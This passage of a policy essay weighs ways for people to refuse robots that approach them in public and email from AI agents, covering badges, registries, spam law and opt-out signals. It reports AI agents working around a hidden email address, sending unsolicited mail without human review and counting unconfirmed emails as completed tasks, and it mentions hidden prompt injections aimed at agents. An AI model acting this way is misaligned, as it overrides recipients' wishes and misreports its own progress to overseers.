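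A refusal badge might already have some force in Germany, because the unfair competition act bans advertising to a person who recognisably doesn't want it. A "no robots" badge would make the refusal very easy to recognise, although this would be a new use of the rule. German courts have also enforced letterbox stickers against political parties. A Berlin court did so in 2001, and the Federal Constitutional Court declined to overturn the decision in 2002.

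Consumer law doesn't cover robots that collect signatures or preach, so a European city would need a separate, carefully written rule for them. In Kokkinakis v. Greece (1993), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for a Jehovah's Witness whom Greece had convicted of proselytism after he called at a neighbour's home and started a religious discussion, because the Greek courts had not shown that he used improper means to persuade her. A city would have a stronger reason to intervene than Greece had if the person approached had visibly refused, since the neighbour had let him in.

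## How could a person tell a robot to keep away?

A refusal badge prevents an interruption only if the robot recognises it before speaking. The robot's software can do this while it picks out a person, follows them for a few seconds and estimates whether a conversation is likely. If the robot recognises the badge later, it can only shorten the interruption.

### How a robot starts a conversation

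A robot that goes looking for customers outside a shop typically works through five steps:

1. It detects people with cameras or laser scanners and keeps a running record of where each one is.
2. It predicts where they will be in the next few seconds.
3. It estimates who might be willing to talk, from signs such as walking speed and gaze.
4. It moves to meet the chosen person, preferably from the front.
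5. It speaks, watches the reaction, and continues or gives up.

Researchers in Japan developed much of this sequence through experiments in a shopping mall, first published in 2009. They compared a simple way of approaching people with a planner that predicted where each pedestrian was going, selected people who did not seem busy and had the robot approach them from the front. Once it was close, the robot turned its body in response to the person's reaction. The simple method succeeded in 35.1% of attempts and the planner in 55.9%.

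The planner's 44% failure rate may include more than refusals, because an approach can also fail when the robot is too slow or the person never notices it. The planner avoided busy people to improve the robot's chances. The same step could also exclude people who have refused, which would require only one more criterion.

Some newer systems use a general-purpose AI model for the third step. The robot in *Using Vision-Language Models as Proxies for Social Intelligence in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) collects rubbish and must work out who wants it to come over. Its software detects moments when a person's gaze may have shifted, then sends the video to Google's Gemini, which produces five independent readings of the person's body language. Comparing the readings guards against a single odd one but can't catch a mistake that all five share.

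### How people respond

Stopping to look at a robot is poor evidence that a person wants it to talk to them. *From Metrics to Meaning* (2026) describes a 12-day trial at a shop, with and without a robot at the entrance. A larger share of passers-by stopped when the robot was there, but a smaller share of those who stopped went inside or bought anything. Purchases per passer-by did not reliably change. Staff explained that the robot often attracted children, whose families had little intention of buying expensive goods. On this evidence, a shop would lose few sales by leaving reluctant people alone.

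Some people are happy to deal with a robot when they start the interaction themselves. In *Peek into the 'White-Box'*, the street study where most passers-by never noticed the robot, people stepped in to help it 29 times in 15.5 hours, about twice an hour.

In *CALM*, Gao, Zhu and Zhuang (2026) had a humanoid robot 1.18 metres tall walk toward 41 seated people, who pressed a button when it was as close as they found comfortable. On average they stopped it 62 to 66 cm away when its arms hung down and about 98 cm away when its arms pointed straight at them. To stay outside the limit of 80% of people, the robot had to stop at 88 cm with its arms down and 147 cm with them extended. The researchers measured from the centre of the robot, so the length of its arms accounts for part of the difference.

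Designers can use these distances to decide how close a robot may come to someone who has agreed to an approach, but not to tell whether a stranger wants one. A robot that stops a metre and a half away can still deliver an unwanted sales pitch. A person who walks close to a robot isn't signalling consent, either. *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* reports that pedestrians seemed more concerned about keeping their distance from other people than from delivery robots.

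No field study from 2025 or 2026 seems to count how often people in the street turn away a robot that approaches them. A city would want that number before choosing among the five designs below.

| Design | What the robot must sense | Whom it leaves out | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body language | Gaze, posture, path and speech | People whose movements the software misreads | The robot takes curiosity for interest |
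| Visible badge | A pattern on a moving person | Anyone not wearing one | Coats, crowds and darkness hide it |
| Phone or tag | A radio message and where it came from | People without a charged device | The robot can't tell who sent it |
| Face registry | The face of everyone it might approach | People unwilling to hand over a face scan | It scans people who never refused |
| No-approach zone | The robot's own position | People outside the zone | Operators ignore it, or the position is wrong |

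### Can a robot read a no from body language?

Reading body language is the only one of these designs that requires no action from the public, but it also depends most on the software's judgement, which is still poor. *PhysiOmniDuplex-Bench* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a test from the robot maker AGIBOT, played scenes to five AI services that can hold a spoken conversation, including Gemini Live and GPT Realtime. In some scenes the services should have stayed silent, because people were walking past, reading, looking at a phone or talking to a companion. The services spoke in 22% to 66% of these scenes, but in only 18% to 34% of the scenes where somebody seemed to need help. Each service spoke more often when it should have stayed silent than when it should have offered help.

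In another version of the test, a voice asked after the scene whether the system should step in. The services' replies averaged 2.2 to 2.7 points out of 3 when the right answer was no, but only 0.5 to 1.4 when help was warranted, so the services may simply have tended to answer no. A robot whose software had to answer that question before every approach would probably bother fewer people, but it might also help fewer. The scenes were replayed, so no robot moved and nobody could react to what the system said.

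The services did better once a person had clearly declined, averaging 2.5 to 2.7 out of 3 for withdrawing politely. But a robot also has to recognize that the refusal was meant for it. When the researchers tested whether the services could identify whom a speaker was addressing, accuracy ranged from 38% to 82%. A robot using the weakest of these services could easily miss a "not now" from the person in front of it, or react to one meant for a child.

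Cues that work in one place may also mislead in another. Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed-Reference Pose Residuals*, trained models on recordings from one robot and tested them on those from a different robot at another site. From about two seconds of video, the models had to predict, roughly one second ahead, whether a person would touch the robot. The neural networks that used people's position and size in the picture caught at most 17% of these interactions. Whether someone faced the camera meant much the same thing at both sites, but the tilt of the head predicted opposite outcomes. Willingness to talk to a robot is also much harder to define than touching one.

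Groups are also hard for robots to read. A family that meets a stranger will often exchange glances before anyone answers. Tanjim, Mayen and colleagues (2026), in *The Individual-Targeting Assumption*, reviewed 63 studies of robots that take the initiative around groups and found that 60% treated the members as separate targets. In 24 of the studies, a robot tried to join a group from outside, and none of these robots had a method for reading the group as a whole before making contact. A robot without one may address one person before the others have had a chance to decide, or misread a head turned toward a friend.

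A robot that relies on body language will repeatedly misread some people. A blind man may never look away from a robot he wants to avoid, and some autistic people avoid eye contact even when they would like to talk. Body language is a sensible reason for a robot to hold back, but if the robot approaches anyway, a person can't easily prove that her posture was a refusal, because the operator can always reply that she seemed interested.

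### Badges that show who wants to talk

People have already used badges to show whether they want to talk. Autism Network International first developed coloured communication badges, according to Stimpunks' *Green, yellow, and red interaction badges*, and autistic people then spread them through conferences. IAU's *Color Code Label*, written for an astronomy symposium, gives the usual meanings. A green circle invites conversation, a yellow triangle limits it to people the wearer recognises, and a red square means the wearer probably wants to talk to few people or nobody. The different shapes help people who can't distinguish the colours, and the organisers made the labels tactile so that blind participants could use them.

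The Australian autism organisation Aspect offers lanyard cards for everyday use. Wearers can show the red one to ask people not to approach or speak to them.

At a conference, organisers can explain the badge code at the door, and most people already wear a name tag. Nobody can explain a code to everyone on a street, but if the badge were meant for robots, only the robots would need to be programmed to recognise it. The badge could carry a high-contrast pattern that cameras recognise easily and a symbol that people can understand.

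The camera has to read the pattern from a distance. If a robot, like the models that Yang and colleagues tested, watches for about two seconds and predicts one second ahead, someone walking toward it at 1.4 metres per second covers about 4.5 metres in that time. The robot would need to read the badge from at least that far away, or check again just before speaking. A lapel pin would probably be too small, and a patch on a bag could face the wrong way.

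Suppose 2,000 people pass a robot each day, 200 of them wear an opt-out badge, and the robot approaches everyone it can unless it detects a badge. If the detector misses 5% of badges, the robot will fail to recognize 10 refusals a day.

How much this matters depends on whether the detector misses the same ten people every day. If the misses are random, a commuter who passes once a day will have her refusal ignored about once every 20 days. If the detector fails on badges at wheelchair height, the robot could approach the same ten people every day. The error rate is 5% in both cases, so testers should report misses separately for different heights, clothing and lighting.

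The risk of an unwanted approach also grows with each robot a person passes. A badge wearer who passes ten such robots, each with an independent 5% chance of missing her badge, has about a 40% chance of at least one unwanted approach, so a detector that sounds accurate for one robot may seem unreliable on a busy street.

Companies that wanted to use smart cameras in public suggested that people could opt out with a gesture, a distinctive sign or special clothing. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, considered this an excessive burden on individuals in a January 2022 draft, according to the privacy association IAPP. The same objection applies to a robot badge, since the person who wants to be left alone has to buy it, remember it and keep it visible. A badge could also suggest a diagnosis if people associated it with autism.

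The objection is strongest if the badge is the only protection, and much weaker if robots already avoid approaching most people and the badge is for those who want more certainty. Even then, visitors who have never heard of the scheme won't be wearing a badge.

### Phones and tags that broadcast a refusal

A phone or small tag could send the refusal by radio, as a browser sends a privacy signal to a website. This would work in the dark and through a winter coat. Shops have already used phone signals to observe people. In the best-known case, a company's privacy policy offered an opt-out that was missing from the places where people needed it.

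Nomi Technologies measured how many people walked past a shop and how many went in. It picked up identifying numbers that phones broadcast when Wi-Fi or Bluetooth is on. The FTC alleged that Nomi collected information on about nine million devices in the first nine months of 2013. Nomi's privacy policy promised that people could opt out in the shops that used its service, but no shop offered a way to opt out. Nomi's website had an opt-out, according to an announcement reposted on PogoWasRight. But Nomi didn't require its 45 retail clients to disclose the tracking and most of them didn't, MediaPost reported, so shoppers had little reason to look for the opt-out.

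The final order, which the FTC (2015) approved that September, dealt with Nomi's broken promise. It prohibited the company from misleading people about their choices but did not require notices or an opt-out in shops, as JD Supra explains. A company that had promised nothing would have been harder to pursue on the same grounds. For robots, a duty to give people a working way to refuse would have to come from a separate rule.

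Nomi's method also had the technical drawback that a tracker must recognise a phone to honour its opt-out. A robot signal could avoid this, because the robot only needs to detect that somebody nearby has refused. Every device could send the same short message, with no name or permanent number. The radio address sent with the message would have to change often, since a fixed one would let anybody with a receiver follow the phone.

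Working out who sent a refusal is harder for a robot than receiving it. If one pedestrian in ten has refused and ten people are within range, the chance that at least one of them has refused is about 65%. A robot that stays silent whenever it receives a refusal will therefore be silent about two-thirds of the time in crowds of that size. If it guesses who sent the refusal, it will sometimes guess wrong and approach the person who sent it.

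Ultra-wideband, a short-range radio in some recent phones, can measure distance and direction much more precisely. The robot would still have to match the signal to the right moving figure in its camera view. Relying on phones also excludes small children and people with no phone or a flat battery, although a cheap tag on a coat or school bag would help some of them.

### The trouble with a face registry

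A face registry would be most like the do-not-call list. A person would submit a photograph once, and every robot would compare the faces it saw with the registered photographs. She would not need to wear or charge a device. But a robot, unlike a call centre, has no list of the people it is about to meet, so it would have to scan everyone's face to find those who had opted out.

In the earlier example, the robot would scan 2,000 faces a day to find the 200 people who had refused, including the faces of 1,800 people who had made no request. If the face matcher also missed 5% of the people on the list, the robot would still miss 10 refusals a day, so the extra scanning would achieve nothing that the badge did not.

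A more accurate matcher doesn't improve the tradeoff much. If it missed only 1% of refusals, or two a day, it would prevent eight more unwanted approaches than the badge detector, but it would require 1,800 scans of people who had never signed up. That is 225 scans for each interruption avoided, which seems excessive when the interruption lasts a few seconds.

An operator could limit the harm by checking only the people the robot was about to approach. If the robot selected 300 people a day and one in ten was on the list, it would scan 270 people who weren't on the list instead of 1,800. The operator could also delete every face that didn't match. Both measures are worth having, but neither removes the problem. The CNIL noted in its draft on smart cameras that risks remain even when a system destroys the images immediately, because it has already analysed the people in them.

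The CNIL reached a similar view of cameras that estimate customers' ages in tobacco shops. It published its position on 11 July 2025, according to *"Augmented" cameras in tobacco shops* (National Committee Against Smoking, 2025). According to Mondaq, the CNIL reasoned that customers had to submit to facial analysis just to buy something, which made it harder to exercise their right to object. A face registry for robots would make this flaw worse, because a robot would have to analyse a person's face to recognise their objection.

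The people who most want to avoid robots may also be the least willing to register their faces. If each operator held a copy of the list, one careless company could leak it, and people can't change their faces as they could a leaked phone number. If robots instead sent every face to a central service, whoever ran the service could track where people walked.

The badge and the anonymous radio signal avoid these problems because they communicate a refusal without identifying the person. A city has little reason to choose face matching unless it offers a large advantage over them.

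### Places where robots may not approach

A no-approach zone is an area where a robot doesn't start conversations. The operator loads a map of the zones, so the robot only has to track its own location and doesn't need to scan anyone or detect a badge. The rule protects visitors as well as residents.

The closest precedent is a registry for keeping drones away from homes. NoFlyZone.org, which opened on 10 February 2015, let people register their home addresses. It converted each address to coordinates and passed them to drone makers, whose software could then keep drones away from those locations. More than 10,000 people reportedly signed up within 24 hours. One, a Los Angeles homeowner who had bought a house on a hill partly for its privacy, told Fortune (2015) that he didn't want drones photographing his life and possessions. After about two weeks, the list had over 20,000 people and seven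 drone makers were using it, according to WGBH (2015).

The companies that stayed out mattered more than those that joined, because they included DJI and 3D Robotics, two of the major makers (Sophos, 2015). NoFlyZone's founder, Ben Marcus, expected the rest of the industry to follow. In an April letter to a US agency working on drone privacy, NoFlyZone (2015) supported voluntary guidelines and argued that most operators wanted to respect people's privacy.

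The large drone manufacturers never joined, and the service closed. In Splinter's *The service that promised to keep drones away from your home*, Greg McNeal, who co-founded another drone company with Marcus, said manufacturers saw no need to take part because residents had no clear legal right to exclude drones. DJI had already programmed its drones to stay away from airports, so the technology was not the obstacle. Do Not Track had failed for much the same reason, and a voluntary map of no-approach zones for ground robots would probably fail too.

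Zones backed by a legal duty would suit places where people can't easily walk away or have good reason to want quiet. Britain's fundraising code already requires human fundraisers to stay three metres from cash machines and pedestrian crossings. A city could set the same zones for robots and add benches, hospital entrances and bus stops. Satellite positioning can be off by several metres among tall buildings, so robots would need an extra margin or fixed markers on the ground.

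A zone applies to everyone inside it, so it can't reflect one person's wishes. It stops robots from offering directions to people who would have liked them, and it doesn't help a badge wearer who leaves the zone. Size also matters, because zones covering every pavement in a city would amount to a complete ban on robot approaches.

Where robots are allowed to approach people, a notice can at least let people decide earlier whether to keep away. The church robot that spoke first stood next to a large information sign, and *Observations of atypical users from a pilot deployment* reports that several people read the sign and left without talking to the robot. But readers had to stand in front of the robot, which could prompt it to greet them, and they put off others who didn't want to wait. A notice would work better a few metres outside the robot's reach, where people still have room to walk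 around the robot.

### Which mistake matters more?

Any detector can miss a refusal, or it can register one where there is none, so that the robot keeps away from somebody who wouldn't have minded. Making the detector more sensitive reduces the first kind of mistake but increases the second.

Suppose the operator in the badge example adjusts the detector so that it misses 1% of badges instead of 5%, but now wrongly detects one on 5% of people without badges. The robot then misses 2 refusals a day instead of 10, and wrongly skips 90 of the other 1,800 pedestrians. For a sales robot, that is a good trade, because losing a discount you never asked about is less bad than having your refusal ignored.

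The operator may see it differently, because those 90 people were potential customers. If operators alone choose the setting, they will tend to choose one that misses more badges. A regulator could instead set a maximum miss rate and let operators decide how to meet it.

The balance changes when a person may need help. It makes sense for a robot to speak if the probability that the person needs help, multiplied by the harm of failing to help, exceeds the probability that they don't, multiplied by the harm of interrupting. For a visitor who looks mildly lost, failing to help might be three times as bad as interrupting, so the robot should speak only if it is more than 25% sure the visitor needs help. If somebody may have collapsed and failing to help would be 1,000 times as bad, the robot should speak whether or not the person is wearing a badge, even if the probability of need is only about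 one in 1,000.

This calculation requires the robot to recognise danger, but the services that Feng and colleagues tested spoke up in only 17% to 49% of scenes that contained a hazard, such as a child climbing a shelf behind a caregiver's back. They also spoke in many scenes where they should have stayed silent, so an exemption for anyone who "might need help" would allow many pointless interruptions. Some operators would also exploit the exemption by opening a sales pitch with "Are you all right?"

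The exemption should therefore cover a warning of immediate danger or a single offer of help, with no advertising before or after it. If the person declines, the robot should leave. If someone lying on the ground doesn't answer, the robot should alert a human, because the silence may mean the person can't speak.

For less urgent help, a person could signal that she wants the robot to come. All Right? describes a 2018 conference of science communicators in New Zealand where the organisers added a blue badge to the usual colours, for people who wanted to chat but found it hard to begin. A robot badge could also have a blue side, which someone who normally wants no contact could turn outward when she is lost and wants the robot to approach.

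## How could a person tell AI agents not to write?

An AI agent that sends an email never sees the recipient, so a badge on a coat can't help. Before it writes, it has an address and whatever it has read about the person online. In December 2025 a group of agents used both to send hundreds of unsolicited thank-you notes.

### The AI Village emails

The agents belonged to AI Village, a project in which the non-profit Sage gives AI models their own computers and email accounts and lets the public watch what they do. On 22 December the organisers asked the agents to perform as many acts of kindness as they could by the end of the week. An act was supposed to count only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it.

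AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), the project's own account, written by an AI model, reports that several agents instead began emailing programmers and teachers to praise their work, and counted the emails. To check that each message had gone out, they looked for Gmail's confirmation and then opened the Sent folder. By Christmas Day, one agent had counted 157 acts. The only confirmed warm reply had come from a woman with a chair-caning business.

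That day an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 wrote to Rob Pike, who helped create the Go programming language. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, reconstructed the steps from the project's logs:

1. The agent found a change that Pike had made to Go's code on GitHub, where programmers share their work.
2. It added ".patch" to the web address of that change, which makes GitHub display the author's email address.
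3. It typed the address, a subject line and six paragraphs of praise into Gmail.
4. It clicked "send" and checked that the number of messages in its Sent folder had risen from 58 to 59.

No human reviewed the message. According to AI Digest's account, the ".patch" trick works even when a programmer's profile hides the address. Hiding an address suggests fairly clearly that its owner doesn't want mail from strangers, but the agent treated it only as an obstacle to get around.

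Pike responded with a furious, obscene post on Bluesky. Dan Abramov, a well-known JavaScript developer, wrote back that spamming people was not a kindness and asked the agent to confirm that it had told the others. Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, replied only "Stop."

On 26 December Adam Binksmith, one of the project's creators, told the agents not to email anyone who hadn't contacted them first, and within the hour he extended the ban to comments and code contributions on GitHub. He admitted he should probably have acted earlier. In November the project had reported that its agents sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists within two weeks, although the agents had made up most of the addresses.

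The project has since replaced the ban with a permission system. Binksmith explains in *How the AI Village works* that an agent must now submit the recipient and the text to a human, who approves the message only if it offers the recipient substantial value. Replies don't need approval. The organisers added this step because the agents often overestimated how much people would value hearing from them, or didn't consider it at all.

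Human approval would probably have spared Pike, but it leaves the decision with the sender and depends on the agents following instructions. Willison points out that an agent with full use of a computer could open a free webmail account if the organisers took its Gmail away.

### More agents write to strangers

In late February 2026 Henry Shevlin, a philosopher then at Cambridge, received an email about one of his papers from another Claude agent. Fast Company's *What happens when an AI agent decides to email you* traces the email to Alexander Yue, a Stanford student who had written a 306-line program, given it web access and a limited credit balance, and told it to decide for itself what to do. Yue took most of a month to come forward. Shevlin had replied to the email, but the agent could not read his reply, so it would not have seen a request to stop.

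On the platform iLands, people set up AI agents that have to earn money to pay for their own computing. In September 2026, Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, told 404 Media that he had received about 40 emails from iLands agents in a week, most of them asking for money in some form (Koebler 2026, *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide*). The platform's founder, Kaixin Tang, apologised to Sebo, said a review had found no human orchestration behind the emails, and added an unsubscribe option.

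Other recipients kept rougher counts. Ernie Smith, a freelance writer, got more than a dozen pitches in three days, most for about $25 of research, according to Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026). *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Futurism's newsroom received more than a dozen in six weeks. A software founder who had left one comment in a long forum thread got two pitches based on that comment, only one of them from iLands (JayJay, *I Posted on Hacker News. Two AI Agents Emailed Me*).

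Nobody seems to have measured how common this is. Journalists, AI researchers and founders have public addresses and often write about their mail, so their inboxes are a poor sample. In a post that Smith (2026) reproduced, Tang said there were more than 27,000 iLands agents but did not say how many send email. Kgomo, in *When the Senders Are Machines*, notes that any claim about scale would need delivery records. Counting only agents that identify themselves would also miss many others. In *Laying it on thick*, the novelist Robin Sloan (2026) says he noticed a sharp rise in flattering promotional emails that AI had apparently customised and sent under a human's name.

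### What CAN-SPAM covers

American law allows commercial email until the recipient opts out. The CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 applies to any email whose main purpose is to advertise or promote a product or service, even if it goes to only one person. The email must include a postal address and a working way to opt out, and the sender must honor an opt-out within ten business days. Regulators and internet providers can sue offenders, but recipients can't.

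An offer of research for $25 is commercial. Smith complained on 10 September that the iLands emails did not comply with the Act, and the unsubscribe link appeared within days.

A refusal under the Act binds only the sender that receives it. If each of the 27,000 agents counted as a separate sender, a person who unsubscribed from one a day would need about 74 years to unsubscribe from them all. The iLands link can cover every agent on the platform, but it doesn't stop someone who runs an agent from an ordinary Gmail account.

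The Act doesn't reach the email to Pike at all, because the agent had nothing to sell.

### Would a do-not-email list work now?

In the CAN-SPAM Act, Congress required the FTC to report on a national do-not-email registry for marketing. The agency advised against creating one in June 2004, mainly because it feared that spammers would use the registry as a directory of live addresses. The do-not-call list carries less of this risk because a caller can dial every possible number without it. The FTC also doubted that it could catch offenders while there was no reliable way to tell who had sent an email.

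Hashing is the usual answer to the first objection. A hash is a code computed from an address. The same address always produces the same code, but nobody can practically recover the address from the code. The registry could publish only the codes, and a seller would hash its own mailing list and delete any matching addresses from it.

A spammer could also hash his own list of addresses, compare it with the registry, and keep the matches. An ordinary computer can hash 100 million old or guessed addresses in minutes, and each match shows that somebody cared enough about that inbox to register it. Hashing therefore hides only the registered addresses that aren't already on his list.

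A safer design keeps the codes private. Senders submit their lists to the registry, which removes the matches, charges a fee and watches for suspicious requests. Utah and Michigan have run similar registries since 2005 to keep adverts for products such as alcohol away from addresses that children use. A sender can still compare the cleaned list with the original and see which addresses are missing, so no form of scrubbing can keep registration entirely secret.

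The leak matters less than it did in 2004, because spammers can now get huge collections of stolen addresses, and a message to an address that no longer works costs them almost nothing. Mail providers also routinely check a digital signature that shows which domain sent a message, which deals with part of the FTC's second objection. A private registry with a gatekeeper looks reasonable today, at least for senders willing to obey it. But Congress had in mind a list that covered only marketing, which wouldn't have stopped the thank-you notes.

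### The European right to object

European law generally requires a company to get individuals' consent before emailing them adverts. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also lets a person object to the use of her data for direct marketing, and the sender then has to stop, whatever its reasons for writing.

Her right is weaker against other messages. If an organisation relies on "legitimate interests" to use her data, she must give reasons specific to her situation, and the organisation may continue if it can show compelling reasons that outweigh hers. Sage would find it hard to argue that thanking a programmer was a compelling reason, but the programmer would still have had to receive the first email, find out who was behind it and object.

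The GDPR also exempts purely personal or household activity. The EU's top court reads this exemption narrowly, and in 2014 it denied it to a homeowner whose security camera also filmed the street. A hobbyist's agent that searches the web for strangers to write to might lose the exemption for a similar reason. The argument isn't clear-cut, though, because writing a letter to someone whose work you admire is a very personal activity.

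| Message | CAN-SPAM | European rules |
|---|---|---|
| iLands agent sells research | Opt-out from each sender | Consent usually needed; absolute right to object |
| AI Village agent thanks a programmer | Not covered | Right to object, with reasons |
| Student's agent asks about a paper | Not covered | Possibly none, if this is personal activity |

The gap in the last row matters most for agents. Lawmakers didn't regulate private correspondence because writing to strangers took effort, which limited how many messages people sent. An agent removes that limit, but using one doesn't turn a message into advertising. emailexpert's *When AI Kindness Feels Like Spam* argues that consent matters for non-commercial outreach too.

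A law could require automated senders to obey a recipient's refusal, whatever their messages are about. This would close the gap without banning anyone's letters. In America, Rowan v. Post Office offers some support, since the Supreme Court let householders decide which mailers had to stop writing to them.

### Signals that machines can read

Since 1994, websites have been able to use a machine-readable file called robots.txt to list which bots should stay out of which pages. The file is stored at a fixed place on the site. A well-behaved crawler (a program that collects pages in bulk) reads it first, but the file can't block a crawler that doesn't.

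AI companies follow robots.txt inconsistently. TollBit, which sells publishers tools to charge bots for access, reported that the share of AI bot visits ignoring the file rose from 3.3% in the last quarter of 2024 to 12.9% in the first quarter of 2025. TollBit gains from alarming publishers, but *Scrapers Selectively Respect robots.txt Directives* (2025), an academic analysis of a university's web logs, also found uneven compliance. Bots were less likely to obey stricter instructions, and AI search crawlers rarely checked the file.

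The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, has spent nearly two years working on a common way to express preferences about AI. In October 2026 Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI said they would support a related proposal by Kevin Kelley of Anthropic, according to Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*. A site could use one entry in robots.txt to tell all four companies not to train AI models on its content. At the end of October only Anthropic honoured it, while Google and Microsoft planned to start in 2027 and OpenAI within months, according to Owen (2026), in *What the new AI scraping opt-out means for your content*. The scheme is voluntary, as Abu-Fadel (2026) stresses in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary*, so it resembles Do Not Track more than Global Privacy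 Control, which is backed by law.

Full compliance with the new entry would not have helped Pike. TechRadar's *Google and Microsoft among those signing up to OpenAI's plan* explains that the entry governs what companies do with content, not whether a bot may visit. It also does not cover sending email. In addition, the person who wants to opt out often does not own the site. Pike's address was on GitHub, and GitHub decides what its robots.txt contains.

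A closer equivalent for email was a "no soliciting" extension by Carl Malamud, which the IETF published in 2004 and which was modelled on the sign on a front door. When one mail server connects to another, the receiving server lists the features it supports. The extension let it also list kinds of solicitation it would refuse, and the sending server would hold back any message with a matching label. The extension never caught on, and it relied on senders to label their mail honestly. Such a scheme could easily add a label for messages that no human has approved, but senders could just as easily omit it.

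Unlike the mail software of 2004, AI agents can read ordinary sentences. Scientific Python, which supports people who write research software, offers projects a model policy that includes the line "Autonomous agents may not contribute." Some agents seem to notice such refusals. An iLands agent called Yun told Futurism that it had not pitched to one outlet because the outlet had a policy against AI-written submissions. This is only the agent's own account, in an email asking for money, but it suggests that a plain notice on a personal website could work.

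Attackers hide commands in web pages to hijack agents, so developers teach agents to distrust instructions they find there. To respect a notice such as "Do not email me", an agent must treat it as a fact about someone's wishes rather than as a command. The operator can arrange this by telling the agent to look for refusals before it writes to anyone. The agent will still miss a notice on a page it never opens, which is a good reason to list refusals by address in a registry that agents must check just before sending.

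### Why a label is not a refusal

Several proposals would make agents identify themselves. An IETF group is working on signatures that bots would attach to their requests to websites. For email, MultiMail's *Frequently asked questions* describes a service that puts the operator's name in a signed line of every message its agents send. Kgomo wants a message to show whose authority the agent is acting under and how to reach someone who can stop the agent.

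With identification, Shevlin would have known whom to ask a month earlier. But agents also need a way to pass a refusal to each other. Two common protocols, MCP, which connects AI models to tools, and A2A, which connects agents to each other, have no field for privacy choices (Rijo, 2026, *Only 14 of 29 AI products let users stop ad data sharing*). If one agent receives a person's refusal of email and hands the task to a second agent, the protocol has no standard place to include the refusal.

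Agents also have little to gain at the moment from identifying themselves as AI. The security expert Bruce Schneier published an email from an agent that said it had set up its own mail server and introduced itself as AI wherever it went (Schneier, in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*). It complained that websites blocked it just as they block bots that don't identify themselves. Schneier accepted that a human might have been posing as an agent, but the complaint is fair either way. Many recipients would delete any message labeled as AI, so senders who want to be read will leave the label off unless the law requires it.

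Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since August 2026, requires companies to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. It is less clear whether a single outgoing email counts as an interaction.

American states have narrower rules. California bans using a bot to mislead people into thinking it is human in order to sell something or influence a vote. The law's definition of "online" refers to public-facing sites and applications, so the ban probably doesn't cover private email. Utah generally requires businesses to disclose AI in a consumer transaction only if the customer asks. Maine requires a notice when people might otherwise mistake a chatbot used in trade for a human.

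Most of the agents in this story would have satisfied these laws. The email to Pike came from an account named after the model and ended with a notice that he was dealing with an AI system. Yue's agent introduced itself in its second paragraph, and both agents that wrote to the software founder disclosed what they were. He gave them credit for this, but added that a recorded sales call "does not become welcome" just because it is identified as a recording. American law likewise generally requires callers to get consent before using artificial voices on the phone.

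If AI agents identified themselves in a standard form that software could read before delivery, a person could set her inbox to reject all agent mail, or all of it except replies.

### Defences that don't rely on the sender

Spam filters already stop some agents without needing the sender's consent. A second agent that wrote to Schneier had to relay its message through another service because most mail providers would not accept mail from its own server. However, six of the first agent's seven messages were accepted.

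Agents with ordinary accounts are harder to catch. Google tells bulk senders to keep spam complaints below 0.3%, but it defines bulk as roughly 5,000 messages a day to Gmail users. The email to Pike was the 59th in that agent's Sent folder. Each email was also different, so a filter that looks for thousands of copies would have missed them.

A stricter filter will lose some mail from people. Suppose a journalist gets 100 emails a month from strangers, 80 from agents and 20 from people. A filter that blocks 90% of the agents' emails and 5% of the people's will let through eight emails from agents and block one from a person. If that one was a tip about a scandal, she would rather have deleted all 80 agent emails by hand.

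Her own agent could make finer distinctions by reading each message and showing her only those worth her time. Shevlin told Fast Company that he might need such an agent. The agent could also reply to unwanted senders with a refusal and record who ignored the refusals. The software founder imagined this leading to one agent sending pitches and another rejecting them, with both owners paying for the computing.

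An agent that reads strangers' mail is also open to attack. Neely (2026) warns in *Anyone can email your agent (MachineMail)* that an attacker can repeatedly try to trick it with instructions in plain language. An inbox agent that can only sort messages is much safer than one that can also send money or share files. Inbox agents also see private correspondence. According to Touil (2026) in *Irish DPC*, Ireland's data protection regulator says several technology firms dropped plans to train AI on private messages that their agents had read.

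A deposit would deal with the cost of sending instead. Thede Loder, Marshall Van Alstyne and Rick Wash set out the idea in *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication* (2006). It works roughly like this:

1. An email arrives from someone who isn't among the recipient's contacts, and her mail provider holds it.
2. The provider asks the sender to put down a small deposit.
3. If the sender pays, the message goes through.
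4. The recipient reads it and either lets the deposit go back or keeps it.

Loder and his co-authors argue that this can work better than even a perfect filter, because a sender who knows a message is worth reading can stake money on it.

If, as before, an agent's email costs a tenth of a cent and a response is worth $50, the sender breaks even with one response in 50,000 emails. If the sender must also put down a five-cent deposit, which nine in ten recipients keep, the average cost rises to 4.6 cents and the sender needs one response in about 1,090. The sender pays the deposit before the message arrives, so unlike a fine, it can deter senders an enforcer couldn't find.

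A five-cent deposit would be a large expense for iLands agents. By Tang's figures, they spend an average of about 230 tokens a day, or 23 cents at roughly 1,000 tokens to the dollar, so five lost deposits would cost an agent more than it spends in an average day. AI Village spends around $10,000 a month on computing and infrastructure, so losing $7.85 on 157 thank-you notes would have made little difference to its budget. Someone as prominent as Pike would have to set a higher price, which might also deter a student with a good question.

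Some recipients would keep every deposit, even for messages they enjoyed. Sending forfeited deposits to charity would remove the temptation. Adoption is a bigger obstacle, because until most mail providers support deposits, anyone who demands one from every stranger will lose mail from people who have no way to pay. A provider could start by asking for deposits only on messages its filter would otherwise block. A person the filter mistook for a machine could then get through with a five-cent deposit, and would probably get it back.

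## Who answers when a robot ignores a refusal?

An email agent can act without anyone finding out who runs it, but police can physically remove a robot from the street. In October 2026, police in Cologne removed one and then had to work out who was responsible for what it had done.

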